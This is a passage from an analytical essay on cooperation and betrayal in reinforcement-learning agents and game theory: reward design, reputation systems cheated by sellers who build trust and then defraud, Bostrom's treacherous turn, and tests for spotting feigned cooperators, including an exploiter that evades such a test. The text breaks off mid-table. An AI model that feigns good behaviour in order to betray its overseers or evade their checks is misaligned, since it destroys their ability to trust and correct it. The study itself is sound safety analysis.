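| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff | +2 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | 0 |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −0.125 |
| Malicious | +5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | +4.875 |

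The last column follows from the formulas if each agent has settled on the move its reward favors but plays 5% of its moves at random. Selfish and utilitarian agents both do better with a cooperative partner. A kindness agent's reward depends only on its own move, so it has no reason to prefer one partner over another. The malicious agent has the strongest reason to pick cooperators, and retaliation does not deter it because its reward does not include its own payoff.

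Tennant and colleagues call the rule-following agent deontological, after the ethics that judges an act by whether it obeys a norm. This agent is the only one of the five that does better with a defector.

### How the penalty makes defectors attractive

Suppose a rule-following agent has learned to cooperate every time. With a 5% exploration rate, it still defects by accident in 2.5% of its games. If its partner cooperated last time, it loses 5 points of reward for each accident, or 0.125 points per game on average. If its partner defected last time, the agent cannot break the rule whatever it does, so it loses nothing. The reward is never positive, so zero is the best possible result, and the agent can guarantee it only by choosing a partner that defected last time.

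Early in training, the difference is much larger. An agent's moves are still random then, so it defects in half of its games and loses an average of 2.5 points per game with a cooperator. It can reduce this loss by learning to cooperate or to avoid cooperators. The rule-following agents did both. In the population where they were the majority, they learned very early to cooperate almost every time, and they picked other types of agent more often than each other. Their favorite partners included the two most reliable defectors: an aggressive agent rewarded for every defection and an anti-utilitarian agent rewarded for keeping the total payoff low. In a poster about the experiment, Tennant and colleagues call this self-sabotage.

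A smaller penalty would not remove the incentive. With a penalty of 1, the rule-follower would still lose 0.025 points on average in a game with a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues report that smaller penalties did not affect their overall results. If agents never moved at random, a fully trained rule-follower would have no reason to prefer either kind of partner, but it might keep a preference for defectors it had learned earlier.

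Rule-followers chose the defectors as partners, so the defectors did not need to look for victims. Both kinds of defector would have defected whoever their partner was. An aggressive agent gets the same reward for defecting against anyone. The anti-utilitarian agent even gets less reward when its partner cooperates, because the two players then earn 4 points in total instead of 2.

### Why rule-followers cooperate with defectors

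An agent that picks a defector earns 1 point in the game if it defects too, and 0 if it cooperates. The rule allows defection here, because it penalizes defection only against a partner who cooperated last time. Rule-followers get a reward of zero for either move against a known defector, so their reward does not explain why they cooperated with defectors.

This likely happens because a single network chooses the agent's move against both cooperators and defectors. When penalties train the network not to defect against cooperators, it may also learn not to defect against defectors, and no reward or penalty corrects this.

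The same behavior appeared in an earlier experiment without neural networks. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had Q-learners play 10,000 rounds in fixed pairs. A selfish agent ended up exploiting a rule-following one in all 100 runs. The agents kept a separate estimate for each move in each situation, starting at zero. After a partner's defection, neither move could bring the rule-follower a penalty, so its estimates for the two moves would have stayed tied. If the program had broken ties at random, the rule-follower would have defected about half the time. Its exploitation in every run therefore suggests that the program broke ties in favor of cooperating, and that a different way of breaking them would have produced a less exploitable agent.

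### What the choice of partner cost

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, at about 70% by the end. With a rule-following majority, it fell quickly in the first 1,000 episodes and then settled at about 60%.

This gap must come mostly from who plays whom, because all three populations contain ten agents of the types that learn to cooperate almost every time (the eight in the majority and one of each of the other two types). Both moves are cooperative when a utilitarian picks another cooperator, but only one is when a rule-follower picks a defector. If the eight rule-followers always picked defectors, the eight utilitarians always picked cooperators, and all other games were the same, the gap would be 25 percentage points. The actual gap of about ten points suggests that the agents chose less consistently than this.

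With a utilitarian or kindness majority, most of the cooperation was mutual. Exploitation was much more common with a rule-following majority, and the victim was usually the agent that had picked its partner.

The rule-followers earned the least in the game. If all eight picked the same aggressive agent in one episode and cooperated with it, that agent would earn 32 points from their visits and they would earn nothing. But the rule-followers learn from a separate reward, which was close to its maximum of zero, so they had no reason to change.

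Utilitarian agents also cooperate with defectors, because cooperating raises the total payoff from 2 to 4. But the total is 6 when they play a cooperator, so they have a reason to look for one. Tennant and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that partner choice by utilitarians would lead mostly to cooperation. The utilitarians took longer to learn than the rule-followers did. Cooperation in their population stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and became stable only after about episode 13,000.

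The kindness majority's cooperation rose to a high level early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, and then recovered. Tennant and colleagues attribute the fall to kindness agents defecting because defection made others more likely to pick them. It is unclear why being picked this way would benefit them, since a kindness agent earns no reward from a game in which it defects.

### Selfish agents among moral ones

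Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in nearly every population, even where they were the majority. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, selfish agents learned to cooperate under the same payoffs and exploration rates.

The moral agents may be part of the reason. Utilitarian, kindness and rule-following agents all learn to cooperate with everyone, so a selfish agent can exploit them without retaliation. With a utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents are of these three types. Selfish agents cooperated more in this population at first than in most others, but their cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Rule-followers also weaken the usual penalty for a bad record, because they are more likely to choose an agent that has recently defected.

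This cannot fully explain the population with a selfish majority, which had only three such agents. The learning method may also have made cooperation harder to discover. After each game, an agent records its partner's latest move as the situation it faces next. Both players move at the same time, so that move cannot be a response to the agent's own latest move. The learning method therefore doesn't directly credit cooperation for the better treatment an agent receives later.

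Selfish agents cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when the majority were equality-seekers. An equality-seeking agent receives:

1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff)

With these payoffs, the reward is 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if they don't. The agent must therefore guess its partner's next move and match it. If partners tend to repeat themselves, the best guess is their last move, and copying that move is Tit-for-Tat. Equality-seekers thus have a reason to retaliate, although their reward has no term for punishment.

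Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agents' behavior to the equality-seekers' rate of cooperation, which was also about 40%. That rate alone would not explain the behavior, because defecting still earns a higher reward against partners who do not respond to it. The equality-seekers' responses to earlier moves are a more likely cause. In the 2023 study, which used fixed pairs, equality-seekers were the only moral agents that a selfish agent could not exploit, because they defected in return.

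Equality-seekers did the most to discourage selfish partners from defecting, but they were not reliable cooperators themselves, because they are just as satisfied with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation. A population with an equality-seeking majority had a lot of mutual defection. It cooperated less overall than any of the other three populations with a prosocial majority, and its cooperation varied more from episode to episode.

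### Would a different rule help?

The rule-followers' reward includes neither the agent's losses in the game nor the effect of its partner choice on others. The second omission does no harm when the researchers assign partners, but agents that choose their own can satisfy the rule by avoiding the situations it was meant to govern.

The following calculations are an argument about what other rewards would favor, not experimental results. They cover a single game with a partner who always cooperates or always defects, and assume the agent makes the best move for its reward, except for the 2.5% of its moves that are accidental.

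| Reward | Value of a game with a cooperator | Value of a game with a defector | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | −0.125 | 0 | Defector |
| +5 for cooperating with a cooperator | 4.875 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Original penalty, and −5 for cooperating with a defector | −0.125 | −0.125 | Neither |
| Original penalty plus own payoff | 2.9 | 0.975 | Cooperator |

The simplest change is to reward agents for keeping the rule instead of penalizing them for breaking it. Both versions make cooperating worth 5 points more than defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, so they favor the same moves when partners are assigned. But they favor opposite partners when agents can choose, because rewarded agents need a cooperator to earn anything. A test in fixed pairs could therefore miss the problem. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used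 the original penalty to fine-tune a small language model, also in a game without partner choice. Such a game can show whether a model learns to follow the rule, but not whom it would pick as a partner.

Rewarding agents for keeping the rule still gives them no reason to retaliate, so defectors that pick them could go on exploiting them.

A second penalty, for cooperating with a defector, would address this. Tennant and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers study agents whose norm is to punish defectors by defecting. Such agents would earn 1 point instead of 0 against a defector. But if both penalties are the same size, an accidental move brings the same penalty with either partner, and the agent has no reason to look for cooperators. It would prefer cooperators only if the penalty for mistakenly helping a defector were larger than the penalty for mistakenly betraying a cooperator.

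Adding the agent's own payoff to its reward solves both problems in this calculation. The agent then gains from picking cooperators and from defecting against defectors, while the penalty keeps it from exploiting cooperators. A small weight on the payoff is enough. If each point in the game adds w points of reward, choosing a cooperator over a defector adds 2.05w in payoff and 0.125 in expected penalties, so the agent prefers cooperators once w exceeds about 0.06. The penalty still outweighs the extra point from exploiting a cooperator up to a weight of 5.

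However, mixing rewards does not always protect an agent. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues tested an agent whose reward gave equal weight to equality and kindness, and the selfish agent exploited it every time. Under that experiment's payoffs, the mixed agent received a reward of 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting against one, so the kindness part of its reward outweighed the part that favored retaliation. Only a very high weight on equality made the agent more defensive.

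An agent that defects against defectors would also damage its own record, as the Tit-for-Tat agents did in the 2019 experiment. The original rule then permits others to defect against that agent, because it does not distinguish a partner who has just punished a defector from one who has just exploited a cooperator.

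## Agents that cooperate first in order to betray later

Most of the defectors described so far defected from the start, so anyone who could see their records could avoid them. A feigned cooperator keeps a clean record at first. How long it waits before defecting depends mainly on how much it can take in one round and how its partners respond afterwards.

### When betrayal pays

With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, always defecting against a Tit-for-Tat partner gained 1 point at once and lost 2 in every later round. The sum is the same if every partner defects forever against an agent that has betrayed one of them. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses are worth:

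2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ / (1 − γ)

Betrayal benefits the agent if this loss is less than 1, which again requires γ to be below one third. At γ = 0.9, the agent would lose 18 points to gain one.

Now suppose that all the payoffs in one round are k times larger and later rounds are normal. The gain from betrayal in that round is k points and the loss is unchanged, so betrayal pays when:

k > 2γ / (1 − γ)

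The threshold is 2 at γ = 0.5, 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99, the γ used in the 2019 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. An agent that knows a large enough round is coming has even more reason to cooperate until then, because betraying early would also forfeit the large payoff.

The threshold changes with the punishment. If nobody will play with a known traitor, it earns nothing and forgoes 3 points a round, which raises the threshold at γ = 0.9 from 18 to 27. If only half of all betrayals are detected, the threshold falls from 18 to 9. It falls further if the agent can return under a new name.

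Large rounds are also less tempting if they come often, because a traitor misses the later ones too. If one round in a hundred is large, the threshold at γ = 0.9 rises to about 22. If at least one round in 18 is large, betrayal is never worthwhile, because raising k increases the future losses at least as fast as the immediate gain. The danger is therefore a rare opportunity far larger than the agent's usual rounds.

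### Enemies who act like friends

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other can show that it is reliable only through its actions, such as consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend, because doing so increases what it can take later. The theory also describes when exploiting a reputation becomes worthwhile. With the payoffs used here, this happens when the stakes pass the threshold above.

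Compared with mutual defection, a partner that trusts the other agent gains 2 points if that agent cooperates and loses 1 if it betrays. Trust is therefore worth the risk if the chance of cooperation is above one third. Larger stakes multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they don't change this threshold.

Suppose 25 of 100 possible partners are friends and 75 are enemies who will betray by the first large round. If all the enemies cooperate in the small rounds before it, a partner with a clean record still has only a 25% chance of being a friend, and an agent should refuse to play the large round with it. But if 50 of the enemies are impatient and cheat early, half of the partners with clean records are friends, and trusting a partner with a clean record becomes worthwhile. The early cheating therefore helps the 25 patient enemies, because their clean records now earn them trust.

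The same sequence appears in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study how reputation affects the handling of secret intelligence sources and note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in equilibrium. Their examples from earlier research include firms that build a name for quality and later exploit their customers, and advisers who find credibility harder to earn because they are tempted to exploit it.

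A cautious partner might begin with small stakes. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, studied this in a two-round prisoner's dilemma where players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. They assumed that some people will cooperate if their opponent is likely enough to do the same. Under that assumption, starting small can raise cooperation, as long as the stakes in the second round are not too much larger than in the first.

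A small first round limits what a trusting player loses to someone who defects at once, but it also means that a selfish player gives up little by cooperating at first to win trust. If the second round is three times larger, a selfish player gives up 1 point by cooperating in the first round and can gain 9 in the second by exploiting a partner who still trusts it. If the second round is larger still, hardly any selfish players will defect in the first.

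### A known last round

So far, play has had no known end. If everyone knows how many rounds remain, a traitor has only those rounds to lose. With r rounds left after the current one, the loss is 2γ(1 − γ^r) / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this gives:

| Rounds left after this one | Points lost by betraying now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 15.8 |
| No known end | 18 |

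Each figure is also the threshold for k. An agent facing ordinary stakes would therefore betray its partner only in the last round, while one facing a round with eight times the stakes would betray with five rounds left. The same figures apply if the game never ends but partners forgive a betrayal after r rounds.

These calculations assume a partner who punishes betrayal but does not see it coming. Two selfish players who understand each other do worse. Both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this result disturbing because people in many experiments had cooperated for at least part of such games.

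### How imitation can sustain cooperation

Their solution is to assume that one player, B, believes there is a small probability δ that the other player, A, can only play Tit-for-Tat. A is in fact selfish. If A ever defects when Tit-for-Tat would have cooperated, B knows that A is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. If A copies Tit-for-Tat, B stays uncertain and does well to cooperate too, since A will cooperate in return whether it is a real Tit-for-Tat player or an imitator.

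Kreps and colleagues worked out how long the imitation must last. They ignored discounting and set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. On that scale, the payoffs used here become 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.5 for being exploited. Once player A reveals that it is not playing Tit-for-Tat, it earns at most 1.5 from then on. With n rounds left, imitating Tit-for-Tat earns at least δ(n − 2) − 3.5, so imitation is certain to be better when more than 5/δ + 2 rounds remain.

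If δ is 10%, that is 52 rounds. Kreps and colleagues also proved that, in any equilibrium that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, neither player defects until the number of rounds left is at most one more than this. A game of 1,000 rounds would then open with at least 947 rounds of mutual cooperation. If δ is 1%, cooperation is guaranteed only until the last 503 rounds. The number of rounds without this guarantee does not grow with the length of the game, so cooperation fills almost all of a long enough game.

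The true figures are probably better than this, since Kreps and colleagues describe their bounds as loose. In an example where A is certain to play Tit-for-Tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although B should defect only in the last one.

Agents can cooperate early on even if neither is fooled. Suppose B knows that A is selfish, but A is not sure that B knows. A plays Tit-for-Tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because B does better that way than by exposing A. Cooperation near the start requires only that A's selfishness is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both agents know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

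Kreps and colleagues also considered a small chance that a player simply enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. If only one player might have this preference, both defect throughout. The other is known to be selfish and will defect in the last round, so even a player who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in each earlier round. If both players might have this preference, they can cooperate until near the end, but defecting throughout can also be an equilibrium. The possibility of a retaliator, by contrast, guarantees long cooperation in every equilibrium.

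Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory on human subjects and found that it predicted their behavior well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible, even if the number of rounds is only very slightly less than common knowledge.

Feigned cooperation can therefore benefit both sides while it lasts. Each round of it earns the partner 2 points more than mutual defection would, while a betrayal at k times the usual stakes earns the partner k points less. Nine ordinary rounds make up for a betrayal at 18 times the stakes, if later points count as much as earlier ones. The partner would do much better with a sincere cooperator, earning 54 points in the large round instead of none.

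### Generosity as a way to attract partners

The players in Kreps and colleagues' model cannot change partners. Where agents can choose their partners, a good record also attracts new partners, which gives a selfish agent another reason to build such a record.

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people respond to this incentive. Pairs of adults could each donate between 0 and 10 dollars in a game where the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then played with one of the two. In one condition, the third person knew the donations and chose a partner. In the other two, chance decided the partner, and the third person knew the donations in only one of them. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, summarize the study as finding that people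 donated more when the third person could choose, but not when that person knew the donations but could not choose.

The most generous people were chosen more often. People were also more skeptical of generosity when faking it could bring a large benefit, and Barclay and Willer conclude that people sometimes fake it. The extra generosity shows that people give more when observed than they would without the prospect of a reward, but it does not prove that they intend to betray, since sincere cooperators also want good partners.

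A later experiment suggests that the reward for being chosen has to be fairly certain. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people who could be chosen did not invest significantly more in helping or punishing than people who were only observed. Participants who were chosen in the 2007 experiment got new money to play with, whereas in the later one the new partner could send them nothing.

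Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues found a weaker form of the same competition in chimpanzees. Two animals each offered a share of some grapes to a third, who could accept only one offer. Animals had a 57% chance of offering more at the end of a session than at the beginning when they had a rival, compared with 37% when they had no rival. But they started lower when they had a rival, at 2.3 grapes instead of 3.5, and did not offer more in total. They raised their offers mostly after a rejection, so part of the effect may be a simple response to failure.

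Partner choice may also reduce the help that nobody sees. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that individuals give more visible help when others might choose them, but less anonymous help, because a partner who is easy to replace is less worth keeping alive and well. An individual's record of visible acts would then improve while it treated its partner worse unobserved.

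### Sellers who earn trust and then cheat

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested whether feigned cooperation works against systems designed to identify honest partners. Other researchers had usually tested such systems against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen programmed sellers to cheat according to a plan, using only ordinary sales and accounts, and tested them against five published systems, including one of their own.

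The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated in half of their sales at random, and a third followed the plan being tested. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, so buyers could choose between them only on trust. A buyer paid first and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated. Buyers reported their experiences honestly, which should have made the systems' task easier.

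An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price, so one dishonest sale earned as much profit as four honest ones at the same price.

Two of the plans involve earning trust first. In the reputation lag plan, a seller is honest for 45 days and then cheats for 15. The first complaints arrive only when the cheating is almost over, and the seller then abandons the account and opens another. With steady sales, this would earn 75% more than selling honestly. In the value imbalance plan, the seller delivers cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones, keeping the share of honest sales high enough to look reliable.

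The table gives the cheaters' average profit over the last 500 of 1,000 days as a percentage of an honest seller's. A value above 100 means cheating paid better than honesty.

| System | How it judges sellers | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | The buyer's own experience | 122 | 139 | 146 |
| Beta | Counts of honest and dishonest sales, from all buyers | 63 | 59 | 126 |
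| TRAVOS | Own experience first, others' reports if that is too thin | 58 | 74 | 225 |
| Yu and Singh | As TRAVOS, but treats ignorance separately from distrust | 82 | 270 | 200 |
| Basic Trunits | Sellers stake trust units in proportion to the price | 0 | 101 | 35 |

Random cheating was profitable only under Tran and Cohen's system, where each buyer had to learn about hundreds of sellers alone. The other four systems would therefore have passed a test that used only random cheaters. Each of them failed against at least one of the two plans, though Basic Trunits failed by only one percentage point.

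The reputation lag attack worked once against Beta and TRAVOS, then failed. By the time the cheaters returned with new accounts, buyers had pooled their reports and found reliable sellers, whom they preferred to strangers. The cheaters made a high profit per sale but sold only a little over a quarter as much as honest sellers. Basic Trunits normally prevents a burst of cheating by locking up a seller's trust units until the buyer confirms the delivery, but the cheaters got around this because every new account came with free units.

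Value imbalance defeated every system that counted cheap and expensive sales equally. Suppose a seller delivers nine items at $10 and cheats on one at $1,000. Its record is 90% honest, but it has made about $1,020 instead of the roughly $270 it would have made honestly. This is another form of the payoff condition from the start of the section, with k at 100 and a record that doesn't show the difference in price. In the four systems where the plan paid, Kerr and Cohen's figures for sales and profit imply that only 15 to 19% of the cheaters' revenue came from dishonest sales. Basic Trunits resisted the plan because a seller needs more trust units for a more expensive sale, and small sales earn few.

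TRAVOS did worse than Beta against both plans, although the two use the same statistics. Kerr and Cohen give two reasons. First, TRAVOS gives other buyers' reports full weight only after those buyers have proved reliable, which wastes time when all of them are honest. Second, a buyer using TRAVOS ignores others' reports once it knows a seller well. A trusted seller that starts to cheat can then deceive each regular customer separately, much as defectors could when agents had only private memories.

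Kerr and Cohen present one run per system but say that results varied little between runs. They did not try to optimize the lengths of the honest and dishonest periods, so a determined cheater might do better. On the other hand, two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which made honest ones hard to find, and accounts were free.

Free accounts matter most when interpreting the results. Sellers who never earned trust and cheated under one new name after another made at least 2.3 times an honest seller's profit in every system. This was more than either trust-building plan earned in four of the five systems, and about the same in Yu and Singh's. When Kerr and Cohen combined several plans, the cheaters made between 2.9 and 68 times the honest profit, but much of that may have come from changing names. Building trust in order to betray it is useful to a cheater mainly where strangers cannot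 sell or where names are hard to replace.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) examined agents that alternate between building trust and exploiting it. They proved that such an agent can always find a cycle that lets it exploit four kinds of trust model indefinitely, including Yu and Singh's. No cycle of fixed length works forever against a fifth model, AER. They also proved that under AER, the number of cooperative acts needed to reach a given level of trust rises with each cycle. Such a rule slows repeated betrayal but does not prevent the first one.

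### A market that left with its customers' money

Kerr and Cohen also name a weakness they did not simulate, which is that a seller who plans to leave has no further use for a good reputation. Evolution, an online market for drugs and other illegal goods, is a well-known case. It opened in early 2014 and held buyers' payments in escrow until delivery. It grew into one of the largest markets of its kind after police shut down its rival Silk Road 2.0 that November. In March 2015, Evolution's administrators closed the site and disappeared with the bitcoin in escrow, which press reports at the time valued at about $12 million.

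Such a market earns a commission on each sale, so its administrators have to weigh the money they hold against the commissions they expect. Suppose a market charges 4% and holds each payment for two weeks. It then holds two weeks of sales at any time, which equals 50 weeks of commission. Leaving with the money is more profitable if the administrators expect to stay in business for less than about a year. Growth alone does not change this, because it raises the escrow and the commissions together. A greater risk of arrest makes leaving more attractive because it shortens the time they expect to stay in business, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Whether Evolution's administrators reasoned this way is unknown, but the police operation against their rivals would have given them reason to.

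Buyers and sellers on Evolution rated each other, but they could learn little about the administrators from those ratings. They could not trade without trusting the administrators, who later betrayed them.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same pattern to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers. While the system is weak, it cooperates, because they would shut it down or change it if it openly misbehaved. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its own goals. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. He warns that good behavior during testing is therefore poor evidence of good goals, since a clever system with bad goals would behave well too.

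The system waits until nobody can punish it. It then loses nothing by betraying, as in a known last round, so it does not need to wait for a round with unusually high stakes. It must also be patient, able to foresee its own future strength, and aware that the developers are judging it.

John Danaher raised the main philosophical objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, who may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher argues that Bostrom similarly rules out safe behavior as evidence against danger, because a dangerous system would look exactly like a safe one. If taken seriously, this doubt could undermine much of what people infer from experience with machines. Danaher leaves open whether that discredits the argument or makes the danger more worrying.

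The objection is strongest if the disguise is perfect from the beginning. The Q-learners in the earlier experiments could not have managed this, because they learned the reward for betrayal by trying it, often at a bad moment. A system that learned in the same way would probably betray someone too early and be caught. The selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model works out in advance what a single defection would reveal, so it makes no early mistakes that its partner could notice.

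## Telling a feigned cooperator from a real one

How much a partner's good behavior proves depends on who else would have behaved the same way.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose 80% of an agent's possible partners are real cooperators, 10% are careless defectors who cooperate half the time, and 10% are feigned cooperators waiting for a large opportunity. One partner then cooperates five times in a row. Any real or feigned cooperator would have done so, but a careless defector had only a 1 in 32 chance of it. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by the chance that a member would behave this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

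| Type of partner | Share at first | Chance of five cooperative moves | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cooperator | 80% | 1 | 88.6% |
| Careless defector | 10% | 1/32 | 0.3% |
| Feigned cooperator | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |

The partner is now more likely to be a real cooperator, but only because the careless defectors have dropped out. There are still eight real cooperators for every feigned one, and more cooperative moves would not change that ratio, so the agent can never be more than 88.9% sure from cooperative moves alone that its partner is a real cooperator.

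An agent can tell feigned cooperators from real ones only in a situation where they act differently. If the agent offers a round tempting enough that half of the feigned cooperators would exploit it, a partner who still cooperates has only about a 6% chance of being feigned (5 in 85). But the temptation has to be real, so the agent loses points whenever a partner gives in to it. A feigned cooperator that expects a better opportunity later, or suspects a test, will still cooperate.

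A record with no defections can even be evidence that a partner is feigning. If real cooperators defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, only 36% of them will complete 20 rounds without defecting. A feigned cooperator that makes no mistakes will always do so. If the chance that a partner is feigning starts at about 11%, 20 rounds without a defection raise it to about 26%. A better imitator would copy the mistakes too, which would also let it pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

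### Cheating at close to the rate of honest mistakes

*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes feigned cooperation among computers that pass each other pieces of a video stream. Bad connections damage some pieces, so most trust systems tolerate a certain share of bad ones. A malicious computer can therefore carry out what researchers call an on-off attack, alternating between clean and corrupted pieces to keep its trust score above the cutoff.

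To see how long detection takes, compare an honest partner who defects by mistake in 5% of rounds with a cheat who defects in 10%. A defection is twice as likely to come from the cheat, so each one doubles the odds that the partner is a cheat. Each cooperative move multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the partner really is a cheat, the logarithm of the odds grows in an average round by:

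0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

An agent that starts from even odds needs about 145 rounds on average to identify a cheat at odds of 20 to 1, because the log odds must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0. An agent that initially thought only one partner in ten was a cheat would need about 250. Clearing an honest partner at 20 to 1 takes about 180 rounds from even odds.

The same calculation for other cheats, again from even odds, gives:

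| How often the cheat defects | Rounds needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Defections beyond the honest rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 3 |
| 10% | 145 | 7 |
| 6% | 3,020 | 30 |

These figures are slightly too low, because the odds usually jump past 20 instead of reaching it exactly. A cheat that stays closer to the honest rate gains less per round, but it can defect more times before the evidence is clear. Few partnerships last 3,000 rounds, so the most careful cheats would usually escape detection.

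Sharing observations speeds up detection. Ten partners who pool their records need only about 15 rounds each to catch the 10% cheat. However, if the cheat exploits one partner and treats the other nine honestly, pooling hides this difference in treatment.

### A trust score that faced delayed defectors

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, tested a learning agent against opponents that turn on it. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning, adds a trust score between −1 and 1 to an existing learning agent and updates it after every step:

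new trust = old trust + w₁ × support − w₂ × dissatisfaction + w₃ × (long-term trust − old trust)

Support measures how favorable the latest outcome was, from 0 to 1, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. Long-term trust is a smoothed average of past trust, and the three weights are fixed. When trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent mostly sticks with its learned cooperative behavior. Otherwise it explores. Its exploration rate rises by 10% per step while trust fluctuates and falls by 0.5% per step while trust is steady.

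The last term in the formula can help a traitor because it pulls trust back toward its long-term average. Suppose trust has reached 1 when the partner starts defecting, and each betrayal brings a dissatisfaction of 1 and no support. With w₂ at 0.2 and no long-term term, trust falls to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, so the agent stops trusting after three betrayals. With the long-term term included and w₃ more than twice w₂, trust stays above 0.5 until the long-term average has also fallen, so a long record of cooperation protects the traitor for a while.

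Chen and colleagues entered the agent in a tournament of 500-round games with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Its opponents were Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect, Tit-for-Tat, a random player, and two players that switch after an opening phase, one from cooperation to defection and the other from defection to cooperation. The agent started each game afresh. It had the highest success rate of all the strategies, with a game counted as a success if the player averaged more than 2.5 points a round.

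Against Always-Defect and the delayed defector, the agent lost some rounds at first because it starts with moderate trust, and then cooperated less as bad outcomes accumulated. Such losses barely affect the success rate. An agent that cooperates until the delayed defector starts defecting, and defects from then on, averages more than 2.5 points only if the defection starts after round 375. Taking 20 rounds to react instead of reacting at once would lower its average by only 0.04 points.

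The delayed defector was also an easy test, because it began defecting on a schedule, regardless of how much the agent trusted it, and every round had the same stakes. A feigned cooperator that waits for a round with 100 times the usual stakes does most of its damage before the agent can lower its trust.

Agents using Emergent Trust Learning can restore trust as well as withdraw it. In another experiment, four agents on the floors of a tower shared four portions of food that passed from top to bottom, and each could take up to two. The researchers forced all the agents to be greedy for 200 episodes. Once the agents could learn again, their success rate rose from near zero to over 90% after about 3,000 episodes. Each agent judged only how much food reached it, not who had taken the rest, so the method works among strangers but cannot identify which agent defected.

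### Testing how a partner learns

A partner that is still learning will make bad moves even if it is learning to cooperate. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché therefore test whether the partner's moves look like those of a cooperative learner. In their setting, different people deploy learning agents on their behalf and agree in advance on what the agents should maximize, such as the sum of both agents' rewards.

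Each agent, called a learning Tit-for-Tat agent, trains one policy to maximize that sum and another to punish its partner by minimizing the partner's reward. It also keeps two models of its partner. The first assumes the partner is learning to maximize the sum, while the second fits the partner's moves without that assumption. If the second model predicts the moves clearly better, the agent concludes its partner is not learning to cooperate and punishes it for one episode.

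To allow for chance, the agent draws 50 random samples of 20 moves from the partner's last 200 and compares the models on each. It rejects cooperation only if the unrestricted model does better in at least about 95% of the samples. It averages over recent tests to keep the result steady. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate with each other, while one of them and an ordinary selfish learner ended up defecting against each other.

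The test sometimes mistook cooperators for defectors. In a game where two players collect coins on a grid, several routes to a coin can be equally good for both, so a cooperative partner that took a different route from the one the model predicted would have looked like a defector. Clifton and Riché had to keep the agents' choices partly random to avoid this, and report that the method needed a fair amount of tuning. Punishment in the coin game also left the punisher with very low payoffs.

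The researchers later built an exploiter that runs a copy of the test on its own behavior. It cooperates when it predicts that the test would catch it and plays selfishly otherwise. Against an agent whose settings it had access to, the exploiter came to cooperate, apparently because it kept predicting punishment.

They then let the settings vary. A tolerant agent requires strong evidence before it punishes, as in the 95% rule, while a suspicious one uses a cutoff of 55%. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round to each player, mutual defection −2, exploiting a cooperator 0 and being exploited −3. Over 4,000 rounds, the average payoffs were:

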